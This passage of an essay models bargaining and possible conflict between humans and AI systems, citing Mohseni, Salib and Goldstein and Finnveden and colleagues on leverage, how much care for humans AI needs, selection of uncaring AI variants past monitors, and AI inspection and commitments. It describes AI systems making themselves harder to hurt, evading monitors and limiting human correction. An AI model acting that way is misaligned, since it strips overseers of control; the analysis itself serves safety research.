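Humans may not get this deal even though it exists. Suppose humans could destroy 8 per cent, but a conflict would cost them half of the wellbeing they had before AI. AI systems with all the bargaining power could then offer about 1.9 per cent, and humans would accept because a conflict would be worse for them. With equal bargaining power, the outcome would lie in between.

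This can be put in terms of p and d, although Mohseni doesn't do so. The AI systems would concede at most everything minus what they expect to get from fighting. The table again assumes that humans need 5 per cent to be as well off as before.

| Humans' chance of winning (p) | Fraction destroyed by war (d) | Least that humans would accept | Most that AI systems would concede | Humans compared with before AI |
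|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 28% | better off |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 6.0% | depends on the terms |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.0% | 4.0% | worse off |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.1% | worse off |

The second and third rows differ mainly in how destructive a war would be. Humans who have almost no chance of winning can still be better off than before if they can make victory damaging to the AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest one way to do this, an automatic system that would cripple advanced chip production after an attack. Losing that production would hurt AI systems much more than people.

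Mohseni assumes that as AI systems become more capable, the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the systems produce. If growth stops, so does this decline. If humans can still destroy 8 per cent of that output when growth stops, they can have a deal above their old level for as long as power stays constant. If the figure has already fallen to 4 per cent, AI systems that don't care about humans will never offer them such a deal. Once power is constant, a settlement that gave humans 2 per cent would be just as durable, by the bargaining model's tests, as one that gave them 7. It therefore matters more to humans when growth ends than that it ends.

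Humans may have some say in that date. In a two-period version of the model, they can halt the development of AI and keep their present terms. They do so whenever the later agreement would give them less, even if both sides could gain from continuing. Mohseni worked through a numerical example for many combinations of the later AI's independence and bargaining strength. If the AI didn't care about humans at all, they halted wastefully in 65 per cent of the combinations. If it gave their interests a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for its own goal, they did so in 86 per cent, because an AI that cares somewhat offers such good terms now that humans have more to lose. The waste disappeared only when the weight was above about 0.995. An AI that could bind itself to its later terms would remove the problem, so Mohseni wants people to build commitment devices while humans can still halt development.

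If humans are protected only by the damage they can do, the AI systems would be better off without humans. The AI systems would gain from every step that made them harder to hurt, such as guarding their power stations or spreading out their copies. The assumption of constant power rules out such steps by definition, but something would have to prevent them in practice.

### How much care would be enough

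If humans lack leverage, a settlement depends on the AI systems caring about them. Mohseni measures care as the weight that an AI gives to human wellbeing as opposed to its own goal. If humans need 5 per cent of the resources, and the AI could get 100 units of its goal from all of them, the weight must be above about 0.89. At 1,000 units it must be above about 0.99. The exact numbers depend on how one compares the two kinds of payoff, but the required weight rises with the AI's ability to use resources, provided that the AI wants more resources as that ability grows. If the ability stopped growing, the required weight would stop rising, but it could already be close to 1.

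Much of Mohseni's argument depends on the assumption that an AI's wants would be hard to satisfy, which he concedes could be false. An AI that soon had enough of what it wanted would lose little by leaving humans a small share. He also agrees that humans would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything of ours. He doubts that this would happen, because an AI with open-ended goals would want land, energy and materials, and it could take these from people without a war by outbidding them.

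Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, such as the one between our cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that the stronger partner in such cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work, and most of America's horses and mules disappeared once farmers had tractors. Domestic animals survive on their owners' terms, a position that people who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid.

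Law could also protect humans who have no leverage. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that what matters is a law everybody accepts, under which people could live on the income from what they own. Mohseni asks who would enforce it. He argues that if another AI did, the protection would depend on whether that AI cared about humans, and that a constraint inside the AI itself would already be a form of care. This seems right if only the AI systems' own force backs the law. It is less convincing if AI systems need the same law to protect them from one another, because they might then accept losses to keep it intact for everyone. Mohseni's model would count damage to the law as a loss from fighting humans, and this deterrent could persist after humans had no other means of doing harm.

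Matthew Barnett made a simpler case against worrying in 2024. As Mohseni presents it, humans need few resources to be satisfied, so an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for humans who care only about what they consume. But humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, and then it has something to lose by satisfying them. Suppose humans put a fifth of their weight on control and would use it to change the AI's course half of the time. An AI with all the bargaining power leaves them control only if it gives their interests a weight of at least about 0.71. If they would change its course 90 per cent of the time, the minimum weight rises to 0.82, so better oversight requires an AI that cares more about human interests.

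This reply assumes that no amount of consumption can make up for losing all control. Control then works like the sacred goods discussed earlier, and the argument doesn't apply to people who would happily trade it for a comfortable life. But the disagreement doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so it would remain even if the AI's capabilities stopped growing.

### Shifts inside one side

So far each side's aims have been assumed to be fixed. But AI systems come in many versions, which people or other AI systems copy, alter and retire, and some versions will spread faster than others. The AI side's strength could stay the same while its membership, and so its aims, changed.

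Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose that caring variants leave humans 10 per cent of their resources and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch one in five uncaring variants and take 40 per cent of what those variants have, uncaring variants lose 8 per cent on average. That is less than the 10 per cent that caring variants give up, so the uncaring ones spread. If the monitors catch one in four and take half, the average loss is 12.5 per cent and the uncaring variants die out. Monitors here include anyone who can penalize a variant, such as developers who withdraw it and customers who leave.

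Selection of this kind can be slow. Suppose a variant that kept everything would grow by 5 per cent a year. In the first case, the uncaring variants grow by 4.6 per cent and the caring ones by 4.5 per cent. If the uncaring variants start with 1 per cent of the AI side's resources, they take nearly 5,000 years to reach half. That is too short if people expect a settlement to last for millions of years, but it gives someone plenty of time to notice and raise the penalty.

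The shift toward uncaring AI systems can also be sudden. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as uncaring variants become common. With a penalty that starts at 12.5 per cent, uncaring variants die out if they make up less than a fifth of the population and take over if they make up more. A fault in one widely copied system could push the population past that threshold in a day, without any change in technology or in the two sides' resources.

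A few very caring systems wouldn't make up for many indifferent ones. When several AI systems care about humans, each would prefer that another provide for them. Mohseni shows that if even one system with its own resources cares too little about humans, and systems grow by using the resources they keep, the human share eventually shrinks until people are no better off than they were before AI.

If AI systems stop caring about humans, how much humans lose depends on whether the settlement rests on human power or on the AI systems' kindness. If humans have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the goods, they can hold on to 45 per cent even against indifferent AI systems. If they have a 1 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a thousandth of the goods, AI systems that used to leave them 10 per cent out of kindness would, once indifferent, fight rather than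 leave them more than about 1.1 per cent. The human share would fall by about nine tenths with no shift in power. Goldstein suggests building AI systems to many different designs so that they find it harder to unite against humans, but this might add to the problem by giving selection more variety to work on.

Humans, like AI systems, are not all in the same position. Mohseni points out that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI systems can't get elsewhere. In one of his examples, a twentieth of the population controls the supply of chips. That group stays above its old level, even if the AI gives its interests no weight, until the AI could do 92 per cent as well without humans. Everyone else needs the AI to give their interests a weight of 0.81 to stay above their old level, even when it could do only half as well alone. The gap comes from his assumptions that the rest bargain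 from a weaker position and have more to lose. But control of such a supply can change hands by election, purchase or coup, and whoever gains it could reopen the terms on behalf of a different group.

### Institutions that do not drift

Finnveden and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that AI could keep an institution faithful to its original purpose for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Institutions have always relied on people, who die, change their minds and have goals besides the institution's success, but AI systems could do all of an institution's work. The institution could store its values as a complete mind and consult it about unforeseen cases. Error-correcting codes would make accidental changes to any copy extremely unlikely, and with copies in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could wipe the values out.

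Such an institution would have good defences against selection. It could restart its monitors from a saved original so that they didn't drift along with the population they watched, which would remove the tipping point. If the monitors caught nine in ten uncaring variants and took half of what each had, uncaring variants would lose 45 per cent on average, far more than the 10 per cent that caring variants give up.

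Mohseni and Finnveden and colleagues disagree less than they appear to, because Mohseni describes what happens where monitoring is weak, while Finnveden and colleagues describe what somebody could achieve with enough effort. Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing for what is feasible, not what is likely. They also assume that AI systems can be given the aims one intends, which they think time and effort could make possible. The standard is also high, since an institution with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years must have an average risk of failure of about one in ten million per year.

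Their argument about outside threats assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could make loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than anyone else, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Two parties that have settled because neither can easily defeat the other have no such institution above them. They could create one, for instance as a joint successor, but they would have to trust it with enough power to overrule them both.

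Without one, each side could still stabilise itself, which would remove one way of reopening a settlement but also some ways of repairing a bad one. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be a catastrophe. If humans had accepted 2 per cent, AI systems that could never change their aims would never come to think that humans deserved more.

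### Only one side can open itself up

Most of these safeguards apply to AI systems and not to people, who can't be copied and tested. Developers could test an AI system in thousands of staged crises, perhaps learn to read its thoughts directly, and return it to an earlier state. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AI systems a general right to privacy, and consider making them keep records of how they use computing power, cooperate with monitors and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave.

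Inspecting only one side reveals only that side's secrets. In the earlier example with a single final offer, the party that received the offer was either weak or strong, and war followed half of the time. If the AI systems make the offer and humans receive it, war is just as likely even when humans know everything about the AI systems, because the AI systems still don't know how strong and determined the humans are.

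Inspection also puts the side that submits to it at a disadvantage. At even odds, with d = 0.1, humans who knew exactly what AI systems expected from fighting could make a final offer of just over 0.45 and keep the rest. AI systems that could conceal their strength might get more, so they would probably want something in return for allowing inspection. Property, as in Salib and Goldstein's plan, could serve this purpose, since it gives AI systems something to gain from the arrangement and something for a court to take away.

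The same imbalance affects promises. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could credibly promise AI systems even a right not to be switched off, because keeping that promise would burden humans without benefiting them. They therefore rely on trade, since humans would keep a contract that benefits them. AI systems with nothing left to sell would have only the humans' word, which new voters and governments would have to keep for as long as the settlement lasted. AI systems might learn to predict people very well from everything people have written, but those predictions would not commit humans to keeping their word.

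A settlement is still possible when only the AI systems can bind themselves. In the earlier first-strike example, with even odds, d = 0.1 and f = 0.1, no division is safe. Now suppose the AI systems can prove that they will never strike first, but humans cannot prove the same about themselves. Humans keep the peace if the settlement gives them at least the 0.54 they could get by striking. The AI systems can accept any settlement that gives them at least the 0.45 they would get in a war, which leaves at most 0.55 for humans. Both sides can therefore accept any division that gives humans between 0.54 and 0.55.

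By the same calculation, which none of these writers makes, a binding promise from one side is enough for peace as long as f is below about 0.111, twice the limit when neither side can make one. Above that, humans would have to bind themselves too, perhaps by handing the decision to attack to a simple program that AI systems could inspect and humans couldn't secretly replace. Below it, humans have little reason to try, because if both sides could bind themselves, the range would again run from 0.45 to 0.55, and humans might get less than the 0.54 they can insist on while their promises can't be trusted.
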